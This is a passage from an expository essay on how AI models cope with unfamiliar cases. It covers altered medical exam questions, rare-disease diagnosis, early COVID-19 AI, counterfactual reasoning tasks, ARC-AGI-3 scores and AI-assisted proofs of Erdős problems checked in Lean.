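An AI system's answer about an unusual case is easier to check in medicine than in religious law, because a biopsy, scan or autopsy often shows what was wrong with the patient. Researchers can therefore write questions that have known answers but differ from those a model has learned from. Most have altered exam questions, while others have used cases of rare diseases. The first months of COVID-19 also show how earlier AI systems handled a disease nobody had seen before.

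### Removing the right answer

MedQA is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions based on the American medical licensing exam, and the best models score above 90% on it. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked whether such scores come from reasoning or from recognising familiar patterns. They took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the right answer in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice in 68 of them. Six models, instructed to reason step by step, answered both the original and modified versions of those 68 questions.

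| Model | Right on the original | Right on the altered version | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.65% | 83.82% | 6 |
| o3-mini | 95.59% | 79.41% | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.24% | 61.76% | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.65% | 58.82% | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 85.29% | 48.53% | 25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.88% | 42.65% | 26 |

(The paper's text and table differ on which models had three of these losses, but only the table's figures add up.) DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained in extended reasoning, had the smallest losses, though even these were statistically significant.

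Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through a case should do equally well after the change, because the patient is the same. This assumes that the altered question is no harder, which is doubtful. A test-taker can answer the original by seeing that one option fits better than the rest, but to answer the altered version she has to be sure that every remaining option is wrong. Suppose she accepts a wrong option 5% of the time and faces three of them. If her errors are independent, she will accept at least one in about 14% of questions ($1 - 0.95^3$). That would be enough to explain a loss like DeepSeek-R1's, but explaining Llama's would take a much higher error rate.

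The clinician's check also suggests that the change affected more than the wording of the questions. The other 32 questions were excluded, presumably because one of the remaining options became acceptable once the best one was removed.

No doctors took the altered test. If experienced physicians also lost ten points on it, DeepSeek-R1's result would look fairly ordinary, while GPT-4o's would still look poor.

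### Weak reasoning or an unpopular option?

Models might also avoid the phrase "none of the other answers" regardless of the patient's case. People who write medical exams generally avoid it, so a model has probably seen few questions where it was the right answer. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this by replacing the right answer to questions from three medical collections with "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance", and instructing the models when to choose the replacement.

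The hardest collection consists of real cases from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. With the correct answer removed and three wrong options left, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the fourth option about 50% of the time when it was worded "None of the Above", 25% when it was "I don't know" and 20% when it was "I need assistance". Random guessing would choose it 25% of the time. The cases and the wrong options were the same each time, so the difference must come from the wording of the fourth option rather than from weak medical reasoning.

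If a model has ruled out every option, "None of the Above" describes its position better than "I don't know", which partly excuses it for not choosing the latter. But a wrong diagnosis describes its position worse than either. When Guo and colleagues offered both choices, with the right answer still missing, the 17 models chose a wrong answer on 71% of the real cases and "I don't know" on 5%. GPT-5.2 expressed uncertainty in fewer than 1% of questions in all three collections.

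Reasoning step by step made the models choose "None of the Above" more often, by 8.5 percentage points on the simplest collection and 2.4 on the real cases. Guo and colleagues suspect that models are reluctant to choose it because of training on human feedback, which rewards helpful-sounding answers. They did not compare models before and after that training, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that training on human preferences mostly increased abstention in Tülu 3.

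The drop also appears in newer models. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, replaced the right answer with "none of the above" in 2,382 questions of clinical judgement. Accuracy fell for 21 of the 23 models and versions they tested, including recent open models such as Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B. All 23 had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The drop may be smaller for models that can reason first, since reasoning models held up best in the test by Bedi and colleagues. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) also found a substantial drop when none of the listed answers was correct.

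A better experiment would keep the right answer and add "none of the other answers" as an extra wrong option. This would distinguish models that merely avoid the phrase, whose scores would not drop, from models that cannot weigh the options, which would still struggle. Doctors could take both versions to show how much harder the original alteration makes the exam.

Real patients do not come with a list of options. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 14 models exam questions in September 2026, with and without the answer choices. Average accuracy was 82.3% with the choices and 50.9% without them. The lower figure probably understates what the models know, because a question that asks which of several statements is true makes little sense without the statements, and because Claude Sonnet 5 had to grade the free answers against a single answer key. Still, much of a high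 exam score seems to depend on seeing the right answer among the choices.

Nananukul and Kejriwal also tested for memorisation by showing the models only the answer choices and asking them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four, but they answered the rest about as accurately. Memorisation therefore does not explain most of their success. A model can have learned medicine well and still rely on the format of exam questions.

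### The Einstellung effect

The *Einstellung effect* is the tendency to keep using a familiar method on a problem that calls for a different one. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 by asking people to measure out water with three jars. To get 100 units from jars of 21, 127 and 3, they had to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 once and 3 twice. After several problems like this, he asked for 20 units from jars of 23, 49 and 3. The long method still works, but most people who had practised it failed to notice that filling the first jar and pouring off 3 is much quicker.

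*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 multiple-choice questions that set similar traps for language models. Each contains a familiar cue and a detail that makes the usual response wrong. The questions require only basic medical knowledge, and at least two of three physicians had to consider each one reasonable for a new graduate.

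One question describes a patient who has no brain and takes anticoagulants, drugs that make bleeding more likely. The patient is lethargic and has an abnormal EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. A brain bleed is impossible here, but the description suggests one because drowsy patients on anticoagulants often have brain bleeds in medical texts. GPT-4o treated the abnormal EEG as a sign of possible bleeding, although anyone without a brain would have an abnormal EEG. The question also doesn't say whether the lethargy is new. If the patient has always been lethargic, nothing may have changed, so the right answer is to find out more before treating anything.

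A doctor could object that some caution about a bleed might be sensible, because people who survive without most of their brain usually have a brainstem, and the skull also contains membranes and blood vessels that can bleed. Kim and colleagues accept that anyone is unlikely to meet these patients in practice. They wrote the questions to expose failures of reasoning and do not claim that the scores predict how a model would treat real people.

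Other answers are harder to defend. Asked about a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, OpenAI's o1 followed the usual advice to recheck a doubtful reading, and claimed that special cuffs can measure blood pressure on the forehead. No such cuffs exist. The model seems to have invented a device that would make the recheck possible. In another case, GPT-4o missed that the first step with a patient who appears unconscious is to try to wake him.

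These errors differ from reversion to a constant because the input strongly matches a learned pattern, and the model gives too little weight to the one detail that does not fit, as RavGPT did with the priest who had married a man.

### Asking for more information

Of the 100 questions, 53 include an option to seek more information. A doctor who is unsure whether to treat has to decide whether another question or test could change her mind. She should start the treatment if it is right whatever the result, and get more information first if one missing fact would decide the matter. Ordinary exams seldom test this choice because they supply all the information the candidate needs.

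The option is more useful to a patient than "I don't know" because it leads to an action. But if it is usually the right answer where it appears, a model could score well by always choosing it, without understanding which fact is missing. Asking the model to name that fact would be a stricter test.

Five physicians took the exam online within two hours and averaged 66%. Three worked in internal medicine, one in paediatrics and one in neurology. Over 15 attempts, the best models averaged 52% (DeepSeek-R1), 50% (DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 48% (o1). Several others scored near or below 20%, about what guessing would achieve. Each model's gap from the physicians was statistically significant.

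The comparison has serious limits, though. Only five physicians took part, and they had two hours to answer 100 questions, an average of 72 seconds each. The researchers also wrote the questions to make language models fail. If they had written 100 questions to make physicians fail instead, with long lists of drug interactions, the models would probably have won. The result shows that the models have a weakness, but not how often it matters in a hospital.

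Some of the questions also misled the physicians. On 20 of the 100, at least three of the five physicians chose the wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1 attempted each question 15 times. Of those 20 questions, it answered nine correctly at least 11 times and eight incorrectly at least 11 times. Since the model and the physicians did not always fail on the same questions, each might catch some of the other's mistakes, but Kim and colleagues did not test them together.

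### Confidence in a wrong diagnosis

Kim and colleagues also measured how confident the models were. They asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days so that the wording varied but the medicine did not. They then took the agreement between the answers as the model's confidence. The *Brier score* compares confidence with results:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

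Here $n$ is the number of questions, $c_i$ is the model's confidence on question $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model is right on 52% of questions. If it gives the same answer every time, its confidence is always 1 and its Brier score is 0.48. If its confidence were 0.52 on every question, the score would be about 0.25.

All the leading models were overconfident by this measure, and the smaller ones were worse. The models kept giving the same wrong answers, so the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tried on trivia would miss these errors.

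Agreement between repeated answers is one way to measure a model's confidence, but a user normally sees only one answer. In *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (2025), Maxime Griot and colleagues asked 12 models to rate their own confidence while answering 1,373 questions. *Metacognition* means knowledge of one's own knowledge. One hundred of the questions concerned an invented gland called the Glianorex, and the researchers altered some of the others so that no listed answer was right. The models could choose "I don't know" or "None of the above", but they generally failed to recognise the limits of their knowledge and gave confident answers even when the correct option was missing.

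Studying medicine would not help a model answer questions about the Glianorex, so these questions directly test whether it detects that it has learned nothing about a subject. A patient with an undescribed disease is a harder problem, because the fever, the rash and the liver test results are each familiar on their own.

A model can answer correctly even when some of its reasoning is wrong. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) asked open models to justify their verdict on each option in 108 questions from the Spanish exam for trainee specialists. Sometimes a model picked the right answer but rejected another option for a wrong reason, and its confidence was no lower than when all its reasons were sound. A doctor who used the model's confidence to decide which answers to check would therefore miss these errors, and the same faulty reasoning could lead to a wrong diagnosis in another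 case.

### How newer models handle altered cases

Ordinary medical exams now reveal little about how models handle such patients, because even new questions cover textbook diseases. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the Japanese medical licensing exams of 2019 and 2025. All four scored between 95.6% and 97.2% overall, and none did significantly worse on the 2025 exam. The Japanese government published that exam after the models' training data ended, so the wording was new to at least some of them. Candidates sat it in February 2025, however, so some of it could still have reached Claude's training data, which run to March.

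Nobody seems to have published results for models released in 2026 on the 100 questions by Kim and colleagues. The same research group has since built a different test, MedEvalArena, which can generate new questions. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) describes a round-robin with six frontier models and still reports that language models do worse at complex medical reasoning than on board exams.

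*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the closest follow-up to the Einstellung experiment, is much larger, with 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. Each pair contains an ordinary case and a copy in which a language model has replaced the details that separate the diagnosis from its closest rival. In an invented example, a breathless patient with chest pain after an argument might be having a panic attack. If the copy replaces the argument with a long flight and a swollen calf, a blood clot in the lung becomes more likely. A model falls into the trap if it gets the ordinary case right and then repeats that diagnosis for the copy.

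For the ordinary cases each model diagnosed correctly, the table shows how the model did on the altered copy. The last two columns come from dividing and subtracting the published figures.

| Model | Right on the ordinary case | Of these: repeated the old diagnosis | Of these: right on the copy | Of these: named a third disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
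| DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 46% | 27% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |

Chen and colleagues examined errors in GPT-5's answers. In more than a third of them, the model never mentioned the decisive symptom. In many of the others, it mentioned the symptom but analyzed it too little or explained it away.

The scores on ordinary cases are surprisingly low for models that pass licensing exams. One reason is that Chen and colleagues kept only cases in which the source data put the probabilities of the right diagnosis and its closest rival within half a percentage point of each other. Some answers marked wrong may therefore be defensible. The source patients were also simulated. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96.1%, which supports the answer key, but the comparison doesn't include physicians' scores.

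Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the effect with a fixed procedure for Qwen3-32B. The model first lists the patient's findings separately from its initial guesses. It then looks up evidence that would distinguish the candidate diseases and lists what other findings each diagnosis would predict. A diagnosis loses points for every expected finding that is missing. This raised accuracy on ordinary cases from 40% to 55% and reduced the share of repeated diagnoses from 43% to 38%. Adding a memory of solved training cases raised accuracy to 69% and reduced repeated diagnoses to 34%. The training cases covered the same 49 diseases, so the memory would help less with a disease outside the list. The procedure itself might still help, since it could show that every candidate fits badly.

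Mercor, a company that sells expert-written data to AI developers, extended a public test of medical questions with images by writing 200 new questions and keeping them private. Among current models, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.5% on the public questions and 64.7% on the private ones, while Claude Opus 5 scored 79.8% and 64.1%. The models may have learned some of the public questions, or the private ones may be harder. It is impossible to tell which from the scores alone, and Mercor has a commercial interest in the first explanation.

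### Rare diseases and recent cases

Rare diseases are a real-world counterpart to the altered exam questions that show how a model can fail. Patients often wait years for a diagnosis because most doctors have never seen their disease.

DeepRare, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and several hospitals, uses retrieval to help diagnose such patients. A central language model takes the patient's symptoms and, if available, genetic results. It passes tasks to more than 40 tools, which search the medical literature, databases of rare diseases and records of similar patients. The system then checks its candidate diagnoses against what it found and gives references for each. In a 2025 preprint, Weike Zhao and colleagues reported that DeepRare, given only symptoms, ranked the right disease first in 57% of cases on average, about 24 percentage points ahead of the next best method.

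Such patients have a disease with a name and a published description, although they look unprecedented to their doctor. DeepRare mainly handles cases where the answer exists but is hard to find. Its score measures how often it ranks the right disease first, so recognising that no known disease fits does not raise the score.

Geneticists who suspect a new disease search shared databases for an unrelated patient with damage to the same gene and similar symptoms. One patient is seldom enough evidence, because everyone carries unusual gene variants that do no harm. A model could help by describing the patient precisely, listing the diseases it has ruled out and flagging the suspect genes. Giving the patient the nearest known diagnosis instead would make a matching patient harder to find.

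*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator, MAI-DxO, and tests whether a system can decide what to ask. Harsha Nori and colleagues converted 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a step-by-step exercise. The system starts with a short summary and has to request each answer or test result from a second model, which has the full case. It pays a notional price for every test. In MAI-DxO, one language model plays several doctors, including one who keeps a ranked list of diagnoses and one who argues against the leading one.

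With OpenAI's o3, the orchestrator reached the right diagnosis in about 80% of cases, while 21 experienced physicians averaged 20% on a sample of those cases. The physicians worked without the colleagues, books and search engines that doctors normally use for such cases. They were also generalists, and the journal chooses cases that challenge specialists. The study supports the claim that a model can reach a hard diagnosis by requesting information, but the fourfold gap is little evidence of how doctors perform in normal conditions.

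o3 alone had already reached about 79%, so the orchestrator's main benefit at that setting was cutting costs by about 70%. Nori and colleagues also kept 56 cases from 2024 and 2025 for a final test. Many of these were published after the models' training ended, and the system did well on them too, so it did not succeed just by remembering published cases. But a new case can still involve a disease the model already knows. Every case in this journal also ends with a diagnosis, so a system gets no credit for concluding that the evidence fits no known disease.

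### AI in the first months of COVID-19

No source described COVID-19 when it first appeared. The disease was new to the AI systems of early 2020, as it can't be to today's models, which have learned how the pandemic went. Two kinds of those early systems had very different results.

Many teams trained image networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans. Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed this work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. Their search found 2,212 studies from January to early October 2020. They removed those that were off the subject or left out essential details, examined the remaining 62, and concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use.

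The main problem was the data. X-rays of the new disease were scarce, so teams combined whatever they could find. A popular set of ordinary pneumonia X-rays came from children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 X-rays came mostly from adults. A network could score very well in testing by telling children from adults, without learning to detect the disease. Some public collections also shared images, so the same X-ray could appear in both training and testing. Alex DeGrave and colleagues showed in 2021 that such networks also used the lettering that hospitals print on X-rays, and were much less accurate on images from other hospitals.

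The other system searched for a treatment. BenevolentAI, a London company, had a *knowledge graph*, a database that stores facts as links between things such as drugs, proteins and diseases. Peter Richardson and colleagues used it to propose baricitinib, an existing pill for rheumatoid arthritis, in a letter published in *The Lancet* on 4 February 2020.

They began with how the virus enters a lung cell. Many viruses attach to a protein on the surface, and the cell then folds its membrane inwards and carries them inside. A protein called AAK1 helps control this process, so blocking it might keep the virus out. The graph contained 378 compounds that block AAK1. Of these, 47 were approved medicines, and six of those blocked it strongly. Some of the six were cancer drugs whose side effects would be severe at the necessary dose. Another, baricitinib, could work at its usual dose, and it also blocks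 enzymes called Janus kinases, which drive inflammation.

Large trials later supported the drug. In one, patients who took baricitinib with the antiviral remdesivir recovered in a median of seven days, versus eight on remdesivir alone. RECOVERY, the British trial that had tested dexamethasone, assigned 8,156 patients to baricitinib or usual care. Within 28 days, 12% of those on baricitinib had died, compared with 14% of those on usual care, a rate ratio of 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.99). Most of these patients were also taking steroids, so baricitinib's benefit was in addition to that of the steroids.

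The imaging networks had to learn the new disease from examples when few existed and most were unsuitable. The graph needed almost no examples because its facts about human cells and existing drugs were years old, and the only new element was a reasonable guess about how this virus entered cells. The graph did not find the drug by itself, since scientists at the company chose the question and judged the candidates. In the terms used for religious law, the search combined known rules that nobody had combined before.

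The two systems also faced different checks. A team could reuse flawed pictures to test a network and never learn that the network had failed. A proposed drug had to work in a randomized trial, which would have exposed a wrong proposal.

The prediction may have been partly lucky, and right for the wrong reason. The trials did not show that baricitinib kept the virus out of cells. Tocilizumab, an arthritis drug that reduces inflammation by another route, also lowered deaths in RECOVERY, so baricitinib's effect on inflammation could explain most of its benefit. People also remember this prediction because it came true. Hydroxychloroquine also had a plausible mechanism in early 2020, but it failed in RECOVERY.

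## Can a model reach a correct answer that no text contains?

BenevolentAI's scientists found baricitinib by searching through known facts, and trials then tested the drug. Language models now search in a similar way in mathematics and in unfamiliar games, often with little human guidance, and they have found some correct answers that nobody had written down. Experiments on earlier models gave good reason to doubt that they would.

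### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues took 11 tasks that language models did well and changed a rule in each. For example, they swapped the knights and bishops in chess, retuned a guitar's strings, and described a version of the programming language Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0. A model should cope with the new rule if it had learned a general method, but do much worse if it had mostly memorised common cases.

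Their simplest task was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine instead of ten. To add 47 and 38, you first add 7 and 8 to get fifteen, which is one nine and six left over, so you write 6 and carry 1. Then 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 86. In base 10 the answer is 85, so a model that slips back into ordinary arithmetic gets a wrong answer that looks reasonable.

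GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2 did consistently worse under the changed rules. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from near-perfect to near zero. Wu and colleagues checked whether the models had understood the instructions by asking easier questions, such as which number comes after 8 in base 9 (the answer is 10). GPT-4 usually passed these checks, so it could state the new rule and still fail to apply it.

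The pattern of errors suggested that the models relied on memory. They added more accurately in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so the training data presumably contain more examples of them. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples in the prompt narrowed its gap but did not close it.

The models did better on logic problems when the premises were true and when the correct answer agreed with their judgment of whether the conclusion was true. This is worrying for law, where jurists often have to reason from premises that most people reject. A model could misapply Abu Hanifa's narrow reading of *khamr* (wine) because many of its training texts state the broader reading.

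Wu and colleagues think models combine reasoning and memory in varying proportions, rather than only reciting. Most scores under the changed rules were better than chance, and models that did better on the ordinary tasks usually did better on the changed ones too. Some of the changed tasks may also have been inherently harder. A musician who knows a tune in one key needs an extra step to name its notes in another, and people might also make more mistakes in base 9 than in base 10 if they had to hurry.

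### The dispute over written reasoning

Base 9 is not really new to a model, since many web pages explain it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* avoided this problem by training models from scratch in an artificial environment called DataAlchemy, where the researchers controlled all the training data. They studied *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. This reasoning broke down when the task, the length of the problem or the format of the question fell outside the range of the training data. The researchers call the apparent ability a "brittle mirage" and argue that the written steps approximate reasoning found in the training data.

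The experiment shows that a model can write convincing steps without having a method that works on other kinds of problems, but not that every model is like this. A small model trained only on artificial puzzles has had little chance to learn a general method, whereas a large one has learned from texts on thousands of subjects and then practised solving problems through reinforcement learning.

The general claim is also hard to test on a large model. Someone defending it can explain any failure by saying the question was too far from the training data, and any success by saying the data contained something similar. Without a separate way to measure that distance, almost any result is consistent with the claim.

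Wu and colleagues tested models from early 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. Their results describe those models well but are a poor guide to what current models can do. Tests are now more useful if the answer itself could not have been in the training data.

### Working out an unknown game

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that people can solve all of the games. It tried the games on about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles.

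When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on hidden games under the same standard conditions. On the same day, ARC Prize published a second score of 99.9%, obtained with a different *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test.

The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. This is a bit like playing chess when you forget your thoughts after each move and have only your notes to go by. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that they still fit. The table shows some of Astra's scores at different reasoning settings.

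| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the harness discarded Sol's reasoning after each action. ARC Prize replied that it uses the same harness for every company to keep the comparison fair.

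Both positions make sense, because the two harnesses measure different things. Astra's 62.7% can be compared with earlier scores, while its 99.9% shows what it can do when it keeps its working memory. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still about eight times higher.

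With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, so it did not win by trying everything. It kept notes on where objects were and how they affected one another, in a shorthand it made up during the game. In another setup that let it run code, it wrote a route-finding program for a maze game, then added rules for combat and for moving patrols. It also wrote a script to compare its predictions with what the game did, which is much closer to how a scientist works than to recalling a text.

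The games are hidden, but Sculley and colleagues would count them as leaked, because at least one other model played them before Astra. Still, a model that had memorised the solutions would be unlikely to score 98.0% with one harness and 17.5% with the other.

ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", where AGI means a system that can learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. Each game has fixed rules and a definite way to win, while a medical case or a legal dispute may have neither.

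### What "unsolved" means

Every ARC game has a designer who knows its solution. An open problem in mathematics is a stronger test, provided it really is open, because nobody knows the answer.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had done something useful, but it had retrieved the solutions from existing papers. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports the explanation given by Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems. He had missed those papers, and "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution.

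Some more recent results were new but used ideas already in the literature. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing open problems. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

A result can be evidence of what a model can reach even if it uses published ideas, since human mathematicians also build on one another's work. It is weaker evidence if earlier papers had already covered most of the steps, which is harder to judge when the model leaves out its citations.

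### Sixty-eight open problems

*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, describes a more careful test. Epoch AI asked Bloom to choose the Erdős problems he considered most important and difficult among those still open in August 2026. He chose 68, about a tenth of the open problems. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The models could search an offline library of mathematics papers but not the internet.

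A problem counted as solved only if it had a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The checking program accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the statement Epoch supplied and uses only permitted assumptions.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. It disproved one conjecture by finding a counterexample and proved another. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Epoch then ran Astra again with larger budgets and different setups, and it solved three more.

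| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The two problems Astra solved in the official run were the ones it solved on every attempt. Every successful attempt on the other three cost more than $300, so the official limit would have stopped it. Epoch spent over $220,000 in all, and most of the 68 problems remained unsolved after several tries.

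The score of two out of 68 may understate Astra's ability to write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, because translating a proof into Lean can be a large project. When an OpenAI model resolved a different Erdős problem, about distances between points, the written proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that was not yet in the Lean library.

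By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Every model Epoch had tested was trained on data that ended before anyone solved any of the problems. These few proofs are the clearest evidence here that a model can reach a correct answer that no text contained. But nearly all the attempts in the official run ended without a proof.

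### Seven hundred manuscripts

Many of the 17 solutions came from a much larger release. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI announced results from an unreleased model. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, and the average result used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the model received about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every result came from one AI agent answering one prompt.

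The success rate is about 9% if each group settles one problem and every proof is right, but neither assumption is safe. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a day because a sign error invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

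Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs by late November. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Some of the questions were so specific that several mathematicians suspect the model chose them itself. If it did, the success rate is an even weaker guide to how the model would do on a question that somebody else needed answered.

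Experts have found some of the papers very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and could not make sense of it. A Lean proof of the same result would show that it was true but not why, so he would still have little to build on.

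### Search needs something to reject wrong answers

A model that seldom succeeds can still solve a problem if it tries many times and something reliable picks out the success. Suppose each attempt has a chance $p$ of being right and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of $n$ attempts is right is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each independent attempt has a probability $p = 0.05$ of being correct, the chance that at least one of 60 attempts is correct is about 95%. Without a checker, the user has 60 answers, of which about three are right, and no way to tell which. Taking the most common answer works only if the right one comes up more often than any particular wrong one. More attempts don't help if the problem is beyond the model and $p$ is zero.

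OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, shows how large such a search can get. OpenAI reports that a group of AI agents reached a solution after about 88 hours and roughly 130 billion tokens. People guided the agents with follow-up prompts based on the agents' intermediate results. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it.

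OpenAI had started working on the problem after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about two mathematicians who were trying to solve it. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's solution used a method similar to theirs, but OpenAI denies that their work influenced it. Either way, a rumour that a problem is about to be solved helps someone decide where to use a large amount of computing.

An answer can be easy to check even when it is very hard to find. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems chosen for this reason. One is to find a curve with certain rare properties. Nobody has found such a curve, but a program can test any curve that a model proposes.

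In ARC-AGI-3, if Astra predicts that a wall will move and it doesn't, the next screen shows that the model has misread a rule, and it can correct the mistake before planning further. In Epoch's test, the proof checker also kept Astra's 66 failures from producing false theorems that readers might have believed. When a person asks a chatbot for a ruling, no such check screens the argument before they see it.

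### What could check a treatment or a ruling

A model can search for ideas in any field, proposing fifty treatments for a new disease or fifty arguments about cultured beef. Fields differ in what happens to the bad ideas.

| Question | What can expose a wrong answer | How soon | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open problem in mathematics | A proof checker such as Lean | Once the proof is in Lean | A formal statement that differs from the intended question |
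| Unfamiliar game | The next screen | After each move | Rules that have not come into play |
| Treatment for a new disease | A randomised trial | Months or years | Rare or late side effects |
| Open question of religious law | Accepted texts and settled cases | As soon as someone compares them | Any wrong answer that fits them all |

Medicine can test an answer with a clinical trial, but trials are slow and need patients to take part. The RECOVERY trial needed thousands of them to show that dexamethasone helped people with COVID-19, and it could move quickly only because the disease was so common. Nobody can run such a trial on one person with an undescribed illness. A doctor can watch how that person responds to a treatment, but the person might have improved without it.

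Laboratory tests are faster, so a model could use them to search much more widely. But a wider search also turns up more useless candidates that pass the test by mistake. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 drugs, of which 10 work. A laboratory test passes all 10 and also passes 5% of the 990 useless ones, or about 50. Only 10 of the roughly 60 drugs that pass, or 17%, work. If the test passed only one useless drug in 10,000, that share would be about 99%.

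A test can also measure the wrong thing, as it did when doctors judged heart drugs by whether they suppressed extra heartbeats.

Religious law has some useful checks. A program can confirm that a quoted passage exists, and a jurist can test a proposed reason against settled cases, as jurists did with wine and vinegar. The second check would have caught the error in RavGPT's argument against the married priest.

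These checks remove bad arguments, but more than one good argument may remain. The Hazon Ish and Auerbach both knew the texts and the settled cases, and still disagreed about whether closing a circuit is like building. A trial can show whether a drug works, but no later event will show which of them was right. Rabbis may come to agree. Mathematicians also accepted proofs by agreement for centuries before Lean existed, but they were at least agreeing about whether each step followed.

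Searching for the best argument without a reliable way to check it can make the answer worse. If a second model or a panel picks the most convincing of fifty arguments, the winner will be persuasive but may be right only by luck. GPT-4 wrote Broyde a strong case for a ban as soon as he asked for one. It is better to keep every argument that passes the available checks. If those arguments support different answers, that is some evidence that the question is open, and the person asking should see more than one of them.

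### Does skill in mathematics carry over?

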